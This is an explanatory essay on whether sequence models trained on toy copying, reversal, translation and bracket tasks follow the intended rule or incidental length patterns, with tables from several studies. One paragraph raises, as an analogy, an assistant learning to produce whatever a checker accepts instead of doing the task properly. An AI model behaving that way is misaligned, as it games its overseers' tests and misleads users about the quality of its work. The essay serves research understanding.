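# When Sequence Models Learn Both the Intended Rule and Patterns in Their Training Data, and Which They Follow When the Two Conflict

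## What is the question, and how can it be tested?

A sequence model is a neural network that reads a string of symbols and writes another, one symbol at a time. Large language models are sequence models, as are the much smaller networks that researchers train on toy tasks such as copying or reversing a string of letters. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers over many examples until its outputs match the correct ones. These examples nearly always have more in common than the task. If every training string has 31 to 40 letters, for instance, the network can learn this regularity along with the procedure for copying, and testing it on other strings in the same range will not show whether it did.

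In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained small networks on data of this kind. In most of the failures, the network was copying an over-long string and began correctly but stopped early. From these failures, they hypothesized that transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, learn a task's algorithm and the structure of its training data at the same time, and often follow the structure when the two call for different outputs.

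### How a sequence model writes and stops

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; in the toy tasks, each token is a single letter. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that gives every possible next token a probability, based on the tokens so far. In the book's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "so long and thanks for". To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. During training, the model predicts the next token of a training text in the same way, and the learning algorithm changes the network's weights so that the token that came next gets a higher probability.

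A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates it through a stack of layers. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. Attention lets one position use information from others. The model compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each position available to it, converts the matches into weights, and adds up the information from those positions in proportion to their weights. A model that has copied four letters can copy the fifth by putting nearly all the weight on the fifth letter of the source.

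To do that, the model needs to represent which letter is fifth, but the vector for a letter is the same wherever the letter stands. Transformers therefore use a separate signal for position. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the simplest design, in which the model learns one vector per position and adds it to the vector of the token there. Jurafsky and Martin note that late positions appear in few training examples, so their vectors may be poorly trained and may not generalise.

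The model ends its output by predicting an end-of-sequence token (EOS), just as it predicts letters. At every step, the last layer gives a score to every token, including EOS, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. No separate mechanism checks whether the task is complete, so the output ends whenever EOS scores higher than every letter, even if what raised its score has nothing to do with the source string.

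### Two procedures with the same test score

In an invented example, the task is to copy a string of letters, and every string in the training set has three, four or five letters. The intended algorithm, or the rule, is the procedure that gives the right output on every valid input, including kinds absent from training. Here it copies letter by letter and emits EOS when the source runs out. The training set also has a regularity, which is a pattern that holds throughout the data but isn't part of the task. In this case, no output is longer than five letters. A second procedure that incorporates this regularity copies letter by letter and emits EOS when the source runs out or after the fifth letter, whichever comes first.

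Both procedures turn CAT into CAT, LAMP into LAMP and TRAIN into TRAIN. They score 100 per cent on the training set and on any new strings of three to five letters. Given TRAINED, however, the rule outputs TRAINED and the other procedure outputs TRAIN. TRAINED is therefore a conflict input, meaning that the rule and a learned regularity require different outputs for it. It is also out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs in a stated way (here, length) from the source of the training data, whereas a new four-letter string is in-distribution. Length generalisation is correct performance on strings longer than those in training.

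The second procedure is a shortcut, a computation that relies on a regularity or a partial cue and gives the right answer on most or all training inputs. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut more strictly, as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every training input and has a shorter description. The paper's smallest example is recognising strings made of a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones. Among all binary strings of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 have this form. If those strings are the training set, a lookup rule that accepts only 01 and 0011 makes no mistakes in training but rejects every longer string of the right form.

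### What a conflict input can measure

A real network may combine the intended rule with patterns from its training data rather than use only one. If it does, the question is how much weight each has in its output. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a model computes a score after each letter and stops when the score is above zero. The score is a weighted sum of two terms. The "source exhausted" term is +1 if no letters remain to copy and −1 otherwise. The "usual length" term depends on how often training strings ended at that length. It is −1 after one or two letters, where no strings ended, 0 after three or four, where some did, and +1 from the fifth letter on. The weights on the two terms are 3 and 1 in Model P, and 1 and 3 in Model Q.

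| Moment | Source exhausted | Usual length | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After TR in TRAIN | −1 | −1 | −4, continues | −4, continues |
| After CAT in CAT | +1 | 0 | +3, stops | +1, stops |
| After TRA in TRAIN | −1 | 0 | −3, continues | −1, continues |
| After TRAIN in TRAIN | +1 | +1 | +4, stops | +4, stops |
| After TRAIN in TRAINED | −1 | +1 | −2, continues | +2, stops |
| After GO in GO | +1 | −1 | +2, stops | −2, continues |

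The first four rows cover every case that can occur on a training string, apart from the choice of letters, and the two models make the same decision in each. When both terms favor the same decision, the totals are also equal, because 3 + 1 and 1 + 3 are both 4. Accuracy on such inputs therefore doesn't reveal the weights. The models decide differently in the last two rows, where one string is too long and the other is too short.

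In the second and third rows, the usual-length term is neutral, so the models make the same decisions but with different confidence. If the score for continuing is zero, softmax gives P a 95 per cent chance of stopping after CAT and Q only a 73 per cent chance. Someone who could see these probabilities would have a clue to how the models differ, and training would tend to increase Q's weight on the source-exhausted term. If the training strings all had five letters, that clue would disappear too. The two terms would then have the same value at every step of every training string, and any pair of positive weights that adds up to 4 would fit equally well.

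The EOS score can be written as a sum because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) expresses the final score of any token as a sum of contributions from the input, each attention block and each feedforward block (the other main component of a layer). *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the step from the total to the scores as approximately linear. Sorting these contributions neatly into two terms is a simplification, since later layers process the output of earlier ones and can strengthen or cancel it.

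### Why good test scores do not settle the matter

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Developers judge success largely by tests, many of which resemble the training data. If an assistant has trained only on tasks where someone checks the result, "do the task properly" and "produce what the checker will accept" lead to the same output on nearly every example, much as "copy every letter" and "copy at most five letters" give the same output for TRAIN. High marks on more checked tasks therefore don't show which rule the assistant will follow when nobody checks or when the checker makes mistakes.

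Learning theory has the same gap. Yang and colleagues restate a standard guarantee for a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its examples. If the true rule takes k bits to describe and the learner has n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n. For a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and δ of 1 per cent, the bound is about 0.7 per cent. But it covers only new inputs from the same source as the examples, and a shortcut that fits the examples satisfies it just as well as the intended rule.

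A model's accuracy can fall sharply on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Yang and colleagues trained a transformer to evaluate arithmetic expressions by writing out all its working in one sequence of at most 595 tokens. It got 99.6 per cent of final answers right on sequences in the upper half of that range, 79.0 per cent on sequences up to a quarter longer than the limit, and 24.5 per cent on those between a quarter and a half longer.

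Models trained to similar accuracy on familiar data can also differ substantially on unfamiliar data. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, calls this underspecification. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created it deliberately by training 270 small transformers on bracket strings that fit two rules equally well. One rule required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other required proper nesting. All 270 models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings, but on strings where the rules give different answers, some followed the counting rule and others mostly followed the nesting rule.

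### Encoded, used and favoured

Zavoral and colleagues' hypothesis is about what a network has learned as well as what it writes. Three different claims about a property such as "five letters written so far" are easy to confuse.

A model encodes a property if someone can read it off the hidden states. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict the property from those states. If the probe predicts well on states it wasn't trained on, they contain the information. But the model may not use that information, as Elazar and colleagues argued in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) restates. In copying, for example, the intended algorithm has to track how many letters it has written so that attention can find the next one. Recovering this count with a probe therefore doesn't show whether the model uses length to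 decide when to stop.

A model uses a property if altering its encoding of that property changes the output, either the token chosen or its probability. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) reasons that if predictions rely on an encoding, removing it should harm performance on a task that requires the property. Researchers remove it by ablation, overwriting part of the network's activity with zeros or with its average over a dataset, and compare the outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that zeros can cause disruptions that never occur in normal running. A drop in accuracy is therefore crude evidence by itself. A change in a predicted direction is better evidence, and *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) credits Ravfogel and colleagues with making that a requirement. For example, removing a usual-length signal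 should make model Q write more of TRAINED. If the removal only garbles the letters, the experiment has disrupted something else.

Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the model on one input and saves its hidden states, then runs it on a second input that differs in one respect, replaces chosen states with the saved ones, and observes how the output changes. For the copying task, one could save states from the run on TRAIN just after the N and insert them, one at a time, at the same point in the run on TRAINED. The model has written five letters in both runs, so only the presence of further source letters differs. If a patch makes the model stop, the inserted state carries the information that the source is exhausted. Finding the length signal would require another pair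 of runs, in which the source has run out in both but the lengths differ.

A component can matter even if removing it changes nothing. If two components each carry enough signal to decide the output, removing either one has no effect, although patching in either one may flip the decision. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives this mismatch mathematically and attributes it to redundancy. An ablation may also look harmless on familiar data but remove something that matters only when the two rules conflict. When Li and colleagues forced every attention head to spread its weight evenly, accuracy on familiar bracket strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average, but accuracy on the strings that separate the two rules changed substantially.

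A model favours the regularity over the rule on a given set of conflict inputs if its outputs there follow the regularity, so the evidence has to be its behaviour on those inputs. Model P uses length but doesn't favour it. After TRAIN in TRAINED, the usual-length term raises the chance of stopping from 5 to 12 per cent, so the model will most likely continue. Results can also differ between sets of conflict inputs. A network might continue when a word runs one letter past the familiar limit, but stop at the limit when four more letters remain.

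Strings longer than those in training put the rule and the length pattern in conflict, but they are also unfamiliar. A model that learns one vector per position has had no training on the later positions, so its copying may break down there even if it has learned no pattern about length. A breakdown would tend to produce wrong letters, whereas a length pattern would produce correct letters followed by an early EOS. To separate these explanations, Zavoral and colleagues recorded separately whether each output was too short, whether it was too long, and whether its letters matched the correct answer up to the end of the shorter of the two. Strings shorter than those in training also help, since every position they occupy occurred in training.

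## What do models do at lengths they never saw in training?

In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) trained transformers to edit strings of zeros and ones. They trained a separate one for each of six edits: copying the string, reversing it, adding a character at the end (push) or the beginning (unshift), and removing one from the end (pop) or the beginning (shift). Each transformer was trained on 28,000 strings of 11 to 15 characters, then tested on new strings of those lengths, on shorter ones and on strings of 16 to 20 characters. The table gives the percentage of answers in which every character was correct.

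| Edit | 11–15 characters (training range) | 0–10 characters | 16–20 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 100 | 62.6 | 0 |
| Push | 100 | 59.1 | 0 |
| Shift | 100 | 52.5 | 0 |
| Unshift | 100 | 41.2 | 0 |
| Pop | 100 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Reverse | 84.4 | 0 | 0 |

The test strings never appeared in training, so the networks didn't get their perfect scores by memorising answers. They had learned something general about copying or popping, but it worked only within a band of five lengths. A single network that learned all six edits together did about as badly outside the band, scoring 15.8 per cent on shorter strings and 1 per cent on longer ones.

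The scores on shorter strings are less encouraging than they look. Variš and Bojar allowed no duplicates, and only 255 different strings of zeros and ones have seven characters or fewer. At least 745 of the 1,000 short test strings must therefore have had eight, nine or ten characters, only one to three fewer than the shortest training strings. The copying network's score of 62.6 per cent mostly reflects its performance on these strings.

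The gap between pop and shift is also odd, since both remove one character. Variš and Bojar don't explain it. One possible reason is that a network doing pop has to stop one character before the source runs out, so it can't wait until it reaches the end of the source to stop. Whatever signal the network used instead worked for every test string of 11 to 15 characters and for almost no shorter ones.

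Older designs have the same weakness. *Learning Transductions and Alignments with RNN Seq2seq Models* (Wang, 2023) studied recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and keep a running summary. Wang trained them to copy a string, reverse it, write it twice, or write it as many times as it had letters. The training strings had 6 to 15 letters, and the test strings had 1 to 5 or 16 to 30. Wang concluded that the networks approximated a mapping that fitted the training range and didn't learn the underlying functions. Attention made learning more efficient but didn't remove this limit.

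### Translations that come out at the training length

An exact-match score doesn't show how an answer went wrong. Variš and Bojar could see this more clearly in English-to-Czech translation by comparing the length of each output with that of a human translation. They grouped a large collection of sentence pairs by the length of the Czech side (1 to 10 tokens, 11 to 20, and so on up to 80) and trained one model on each group.

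Each model did best on test sentences whose Czech reference translations were about as long as those it had trained on, and did worse as the lengths moved further from that range, mainly because its outputs stayed close to the training lengths. Models trained on short sentences wrote short translations. The model trained on sentences of 71 to 80 tokens wrote translations up to ten times too long when the reference had ten tokens or fewer.

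One test sentence was about a company that doesn't collect its mail and closed its official headquarters in Žižkov, a district of Prague, more than six years ago. The model trained only on the shortest sentences kept the mail and the closure but dropped the district and the date, and its output was still a complete and fairly fluent sentence. The model trained on 51 to 60 tokens translated the whole sentence, then translated it again in slightly different words. In translation, then, the length pattern affected which parts of the source appeared in the output as well as where the output stopped.

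Variš and Bojar tested whether translation systems do badly on long sentences because they can't connect words far apart. They joined short sentence pairs into artificial training examples of 51 to 60 tokens. A model trained on examples made from two or three sentences each did about as well on long sentences as one trained on genuinely long ones. The artificial examples contained no grammatical links across such distances, so most of the poor performance must have had a simpler cause than trouble connecting distant words. But when each example was made from about six pieces of at most ten tokens, performance fell on test sentences above roughly 40 tokens, possibly because the model had never been trained on dependencies longer than ten tokens.

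Training on joined sentences makes long outputs familiar, but it also gives the model practice at late positions in a sequence. Either effect could have produced the improvement, and this experiment doesn't show which one did.

### Copy, flip and reverse

The 2024 experiment used smaller networks, simpler tasks and a finer measure of errors. Zavoral and colleagues chose three functions on strings with a two-letter alphabet. Copy repeats the string, flip swaps each letter for the other, and reverse writes the string backwards. The networks were sequence-to-sequence transformers, in which an encoder reads the source and a decoder writes the output. They had one layer and one attention head, so each attention step could form only one pattern of weights over positions in the sequence.

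For the copy function, the network has to find the right source letter and write it. For flip, it finds the letter in the same place but changes it. For reverse, the letter stays the same, but its place in the source depends on the length of the string. The fifth output letter is the fifth from the end, which is the 27th letter of a 31-letter string and the 36th of a 40-letter string.

In the simple variant of each task, the output is only the result. The networks mostly failed on strings longer than those in training, often by stopping early after a correct beginning. Luck can't explain the correct beginnings, because with two letters to choose from, the chance of guessing 30 in a row is about one in a billion.

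On strings shorter than those in training, networks that specialised in copying or flipping wrote the right letters and stopped in the right place, even though no training output had ended so soon. Reversing still failed on these shorter strings.

On short strings, the models followed the function rather than the length pattern in two of the three tasks, which doesn't fit well with the hypothesis that models often follow the structure of their training data over the intended rule.

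### The padding conflict

If the total length of the output causes a network's errors, making every output equally long should help. In the padded variant, the network writes the result and then adds padding tokens, which have no other meaning, until the output reaches 70 tokens. The correct output is then 70 tokens long for every input, including inputs not seen in training.

Padding removes one conflict but creates another. Results in training had 31 to 40 tokens and were padded to 70, so each was followed by 30 to 39 padding tokens. A network could therefore learn both that outputs have 70 tokens and that they end with 30 to 39 padding tokens. Both patterns hold in the training data, but they conflict for a ten-token result, which needs 60 padding tokens to reach 70. If the network instead stops after 39 padding tokens, the most it saw in training, the output has 49 tokens.

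| Tokens in the result | Padding needed to reach 70 | Total length with familiar padding (30–39) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 40–49 |
| 20 | 50 | 50–59 |
| 35 | 35 | 65–74 |
| 50 | 20 | 80–89 |

Here the total length of 70 is both a pattern in the training data and part of the task, so a network that follows it gives the right answer. The amount of padding is an accidental regularity. A network that repeats the amount it saw in training stops before 70 when the result is shorter than those in training, and goes past 70 when the result is longer.

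Zavoral and colleagues found that the length of a segment within the output may matter as much as the length of the whole. Length effects persisted even when the total was fixed. Some outputs ended after only 5 to 15 padding tokens, which a preference for 30 to 39 padding tokens can't explain. A preference for 70 tokens in total could explain them only if the result before the padding had 55 to 65 tokens. The networks' endings were more irregular than either pattern alone would predict, so "length-based overfitting" is better understood as several possible effects than as a single learned number.

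The padded variant also helps test whether networks fail on longer strings because the later output positions are new to them. In the simple variant, output positions beyond 41 never occur in training. In the padded variant, every position up to 70 occurs, but positions 41 to 70 only ever hold padding. If a network trained on the padded variant copies a 50-letter string correctly up to the 40th letter and then switches to padding, new positions can't be the cause, since the network has seen those positions in training, though never with a letter in them.

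### The answer can depend on when training stops

The outputs of the 2024 networks also changed from one epoch (one pass through the training data) to the next. Once a network answers all the training examples correctly, further training is unlikely to settle a conflict that never comes up in them, but it still changes the weights. The same network saved at two times can therefore behave differently at new lengths.

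*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of this kind in transformer language models with 400 million parameters, about the size of early commercial ones. The researchers trained the models on texts of about 2,000 tokens and repeatedly tested them on longer ones. With weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero), which is part of the usual set-up, performance on longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then got worse. Without it, performance peaked at about 44,000 steps, and the peak was 55 per cent higher on a set of retrieval tasks. That model's score also fell, to almost half its maximum by the end of training.

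Dropout, which randomly sets some elements of the hidden states to zero during training, greatly reduced the decline. But it doesn't work reliably, since the string-editing networks of 2021 also trained with dropout and still got every longer string wrong. Vasylenko and colleagues found that the usual place for dropout in the network creates a mismatch between training and later use, and that moving it helps.

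Like Variš and Bojar, they call the problem "length-based overfitting", but their tests measured how well a model predicts or retrieves text in a long document and didn't involve a rule about where to stop. The decline shows that models can become more dependent on their training length as training continues, but not that they have learned to end their outputs at that length.

### Familiar positions can produce the same correct letters

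The correct beginnings on over-long strings are weaker evidence of general copying than they first appear. The first 40 letters of a 50-letter string occupy the same positions as the letters of a 40-letter training string. A network could therefore write them using 40 separate rules, one for copying the letter at each position, and have no rule for the 41st. It would write the same correct prefix as a network that had learned to copy at any length but stopped because of a length pattern.

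The early ending doesn't distinguish the two networks either. Suppose all lengths from 31 to 40 were equally common in training. Output slots 1 to 31 would always hold a letter. EOS would be the correct output in slot 32 for one string in ten, in slot 40 for half of the strings that got that far, and in slot 41 for every string that reached it. The network would therefore have been trained many times to output EOS in slot 41. A habit attached to that slot would produce the same behaviour as a general belief-like pattern such as "no output has more than 40 letters".

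Correct letters followed by an early EOS are evidence against a general breakdown at unfamiliar lengths, but they don't show whether the network could have produced the 41st letter. If it couldn't, it had learned a single procedure with a built-in limit, and there was no conflict between the intended rule and a pattern in the training data.

Stopping correctly on a short string is harder to explain by slot number alone. For a ten-letter string, EOS belongs in slot 11, where the training outputs always had a letter. A network that relied on the slot number would keep writing, so one that stops must be responding to the end of the source.

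*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way for a two-layer transformer to stop at the right point, which is to treat the end of the source as one more symbol to copy. At each step the transformer looks up the next source position. It writes the letter it finds there, or EOS if it finds the end-of-source marker. A network that worked this way would handle short strings without a separate rule for stopping. The 2024 copy and flip networks succeeded on short strings, which suggests that they had learned something similar, at least for positions they had seen in training.

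The 2021 copying network made far more mistakes on short strings. It had eight attention heads instead of one and was trained on strings of 11 to 15 characters instead of 31 to 40, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to tell whether either change was responsible.

A further experiment by Variš and Bojar partly avoids the problem with positions. They took a translation model trained on sentences of all lengths and trained it for 30 more epochs on sentences from a single length group. The model had already trained on late positions, so a later failure there couldn't be due to the positions being new. It still got worse at other lengths, and much more so on sentences longer than those in the extra training than on shorter ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the model had learned a preference for certain lengths or had lost some of its skill at late positions. But it does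 rule out the simplest form of the objection, that models fail on long sequences only because they never trained at those positions.

### Changing how a model represents position

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) make the strongest form of the objection in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They hold that a model that encodes absolute positions, counted from the start of the sequence, is structurally unable to generalise to longer sequences than it trained on. If so, such a model's failures on long strings are not evidence that it favours another pattern over the rule, because it could not have followed the rule at those lengths.

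Encoding the distance between two tokens instead, which Variš and Bojar had named as a promising direction, isn't enough to make copying work at longer lengths. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 1 and 12 layers to copy strings of 1 to 100 letters, built from only two distinct letters, using four standard ways of handling position. After enough training on strings in which one letter was often much more common than the other, the models copied almost perfectly within the training range, but this accuracy didn't extend to longer strings with any of the four methods.

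Their models had no separate encoder, and the source and copy formed one sequence with three marker tokens between them. In a string of n letters, each letter was therefore n + 3 tokens from its copy. This distance never exceeded 103 in training, but it is 153 for every letter in a 150-letter string. Unlike an encoder-decoder network, the model must therefore look back over a distance it has never used for copying, even to copy the first letter of a string longer than those in training.

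A model can copy a text without measuring distance by searching the source for the letters it has just written. After writing ABBA, for example, it finds ABBA in the source and writes whatever comes next. Wen and colleagues examined attention in a small trained model and found that it combined this matching with a method based on position. Matching fails when the same few letters occur in several places, and the position-based method didn't work reliably beyond the lengths seen in training. Such a model can therefore fail at new lengths because both ways of copying are incomplete, even if it has learned no preference about output length.

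When source and copy were arranged as two rows of a grid, with each letter directly above its copy, a one-layer model trained on the same lengths copied strings more than 1,000 times longer. The training data had not changed, so the 100-letter limit alone can't have caused the other models to fail.

Guo and colleagues trained models to copy strings of 1 to 2,000 letters and counted a copy as correct only if the end marker (EOS) was also right. One two-layer design encoded distance from the start of the source or of the copy as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. It was perfect up to 2,000 letters, and between 2,008 and 5,000 it averaged 98.0 per cent accuracy on random strings. At 5,008 letters it got 0.35 per cent right. Accuracy collapsed because the combinations of remainders repeat after 5,005 positions (5 × 7 × 11 × 13), so the model can no longer distinguish certain positions.

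The training data in that experiment also had a maximum length, as in the 2024 one, but the model went past it without trouble. Its limit came from how it represented position. The length pattern was also much weaker than in the 2024 data. When lengths range evenly from 1 to 2,000, only one string in 2,000 ends at the maximum, and the number of letters already in the output is little help in predicting where it will end. That number is very useful when lengths range from 31 to 40. Learning a length pattern would therefore have improved the 2024 networks' predictions more, which makes it more plausible that they learned one.

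A comparison model in the same experiment used the same remainders, but only to influence which positions received attention, not the information that came back from them. At 2,000 letters, on strings of a single repeated letter, it got every letter right but never stopped in the right place. On random strings of that length, which were also within its training range, it got about 5 per cent of the letters right, close to what guessing among 26 letters would give. Getting the letters right on the repetitive strings required no copying, only writing the same letter again. The strings in the 2024 study couldn't be handled this way, but the result shows that a model can produce the right letters without stopping in the right place.

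### Length is rarely the only thing that changes

Longer inputs can also differ from training inputs in their content. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers, with no position signal, to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. All the models reached perfect accuracy on lists of that size. But they settled on one of two methods depending on their random starting weights, and only one method kept working on longer lists.

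The failing models couldn't sort runs of consecutive numbers, such as 41, 42 and 43. This hardly mattered at the training length, because numbers picked at random are usually further apart. The average gap between neighbours is about 15 when 32 numbers are picked from 1 to 512, but only 2 when 256 are picked. Longer lists therefore contain many more of the close pairs that were rare in training. The models also failed on short lists of consecutive numbers. Someone who looked only at accuracy by length might have concluded that they had learned to rely on lists having 16 numbers.

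The same caution applies to copying. A 40-letter string over two letters contains 36 overlapping groups of five letters, but only 32 different groups are possible, so at least one must occur twice. In an 80-letter string, each group occurs more than twice on average. A network that finds its place by matching recent letters will lose it more often on longer strings for this reason alone. The correct prefixes in the 2024 results are evidence against this explanation, since a network that had lost its place would probably continue with wrong letters.

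Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, propose an explanation that involves no learned pattern. A computer stores a model's hidden states with limited precision, so the model has a finite number of distinguishable states and can produce only a finite number of different outputs. The number of possible strings multiplies with every added token, so beyond some length the model can produce almost none of them, whatever the prompt.

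In one experiment, pretrained language models were trained further to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens. Accuracy stayed near 100 per cent on short strings, then fell abruptly at a length that differed between models. All the models had the same upper limit in this extra training, so a learned maximum of 50 doesn't by itself explain why their accuracy fell at different lengths.

Capacity can't explain the results on string editing, though. The 2021 copying network got every test string of 11 to 15 characters right and none of those with 16 to 20. Going from 15 to 16 characters doubles the number of possible strings of zeros and ones, from 32,768 to 65,536, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if six different networks all ran out of states exactly where their training range ended. A shortage of states also wouldn't explain why a network fails on shorter strings, since there are fewer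 of them. The evidence that capacity limits the larger models is incomplete too. Meyer and colleagues closely compared one of their mathematical limits with experiments that searched for a prompt to produce a given text, but they left the numerical test of the limit that applies to copying for future work.

None of these later experiments repeats the comparison between simple and padded outputs. They make it less likely that every failure at new lengths has the same cause, and they show that copying models can extend to much longer strings under other conditions. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) also shows this, with models that began with strings of up to 10 letters and reached over 120 by training on their own outputs.

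### What one layer can do

The networks' failure on the reverse task is the hardest of the 2024 results to interpret, because the networks may have been too small for it. To reverse a string, a network has to work out where the string ends and then count back from there. A single layer has to do both at once. With two layers, the first could record how far each letter is from the end, and the second could use those distances to pick the right letter. If one layer isn't enough, the network never learned the rule, so its failure can't show whether it would follow length patterns over the rule.

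This worry is reasonable, because Wen and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer of the kind they study can copy every string of up to five letters from a two-letter alphabet if its position signal depends only on the distance between tokens. The distance from a letter to its copy changes with the length of the string. The theorem doesn't cover the 2024 networks, whose separate encoder and decoder make copying easier. If both number their positions from the start, the fifth output letter always comes from position five. But when the network has to reverse the string, the position to look up depends on the string's length.

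The 2021 reversing network also had only one layer in its encoder and one in its decoder, and it got 84.4 per cent of strings right within the training range. One layer can evidently manage much of the task over a narrow range of lengths. But that network, which had eight heads, got no strings right outside the range, so it is no evidence that one layer can learn reversal as a general rule. A fair test would repeat the 2024 experiment with two or more layers and check whether the results for reverse then resemble those for copy and flip.

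Zavoral and colleagues drew their conclusions only from the networks' outputs, not their hidden states. They have good evidence that a length pattern influences the endings in copy and flip, where the letters are right but the ending is wrong. The evidence that the copying rule is still available beyond the 40th letter is much weaker, because the network stops before writing anything there. Blocking the EOS token and letting the network continue would test this directly.

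## Is the rule still present in a model that stops too early?

Blocking the end-of-sequence (EOS) token shows whether a network that stops too early could have continued correctly. At every step, the program running the network sets the probability of EOS to zero and picks the most likely remaining token, until the output is as long as the correct answer. A network that copies TRAINED as TRAIN must then add two more letters. If it adds ED, it could already follow the rule, and its only error was stopping too early.

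If the network adds the wrong letters when EOS is forbidden, it may never have learned the rule for strings of that length. Alternatively, learning to predict EOS may have disrupted the rule at late positions, which forbidding EOS afterwards can't repair. Training a second network on the same data with every EOS token removed helps to tell which happened. The second network is useless in practice because it never stops, but if it continues correctly where the first one fails, learning to predict EOS caused the first one's errors.

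*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) compared networks trained with and without EOS on bracket strings, commands for a simulated robot, and translation.

### Closing brackets at ten times the training length

In the bracket task, a network reads a string of round and square brackets and predicts the next one. The most recently opened bracket must close first, so after "([" the next closing bracket must be "]". The network has to remember which brackets are open. Newman and colleagues limited the number open at once to 4, 6 or 8. They used very small LSTMs, which are recurrent networks whose memory can work as a counter.

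At each point where a bracket could close, a network was counted as correct if it put more than 80 per cent of its probability for closing brackets on the correct type. The score averages these results over different distances between the opening and closing brackets. A network that always chose a type confidently but at random would score about 0.5. The table gives medians of five training runs, and all the networks scored perfectly at the lengths used in training.

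| Depth limit | Training lengths | Test lengths | With EOS | Without EOS | Without EOS, random cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.0 |

The score compares closing brackets only with each other, so a high probability of EOS can't lower it directly. The networks trained with EOS had become worse at remembering brackets on long strings, which is a separate problem from stopping too early.

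To see why, Newman and colleagues plotted the hidden states along the two directions in which they varied most. The points formed clusters, each corresponding to a particular set of open brackets. In the networks trained with EOS, the clusters were also stretched out by position, with hidden states from early in a string at one end and those from later in the string closer to the other. Newman and colleagues call these clusters "length manifolds". On strings longer than those in training, the hidden states bunched up at the tips of the clusters or left them, and the network no longer moved reliably from one cluster to the next as brackets opened and closed. The networks trained without EOS showed much less of this stretching.

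The last column of the table is better evidence that tracking length caused the errors than the plots, which don't prove it on their own. Even without EOS, the training strings contained a clue about length. Every string ended with all its brackets closed, so closing brackets were more common near the end. Newman and colleagues removed this clue by cutting a random number of brackets off the end of each training string. The networks then scored 1.0 at all three depth limits.

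The task's design made length unusually useful for predicting EOS. A string can legally end whenever all its brackets are closed, but with a depth limit of 4, for example, no training string ended before its 88th bracket. A model therefore had to track position to predict EOS well, although position plays no part in matching brackets. The length signal improved EOS prediction but harmed bracket matching on long strings.

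Even the networks trained without EOS represented where a string could end. Newman and colleagues trained a probe to tell from the hidden states whether all the brackets were closed. On the long test strings, the probe was right 92 per cent of the time for a depth limit of 4 and 100 per cent of the time for the other two limits. On this task, at least, a separate component could decide when to stop, so the network wouldn't need to learn EOS.

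### Robot commands

The second task used SCAN, in which a network translates simple commands into sequences of actions, such as "walk left twice" into TURN_LEFT WALK TURN_LEFT WALK. In SCAN's standard length test, the training outputs have at most 22 actions and the test outputs have up to 48. Newman and colleagues also tried higher limits on the training outputs. The table shows the proportion of test outputs that were entirely correct for some of these limits. "Free" means that a network trained with EOS could end its output at any point, and "blocked" means that the researchers made it continue to the correct length. They also cut the outputs of the networks trained without EOS at the correct length.

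| Longest training output | LSTM, free | LSTM, blocked | LSTM, no EOS | Transformer, free | Transformer, blocked | Transformer, no EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 26 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 33 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

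With a limit of 22, the transformer got nothing right when it could stop on its own and about half right when EOS was blocked. Training without EOS added only five percentage points more. The transformer had therefore learned much of what it needed to write the longer outputs, but it stopped too early. With a limit of 40, blocking EOS raised the same design's accuracy from 0 to 97 per cent.

In the LSTM with a limit of 22, blocking EOS made almost no difference, but training without EOS raised the score to 0.61. Learning to stop had damaged the computation that chose the actions. When forced to continue past the training length, this LSTM tended to repeat its last action or produce unrelated ones.

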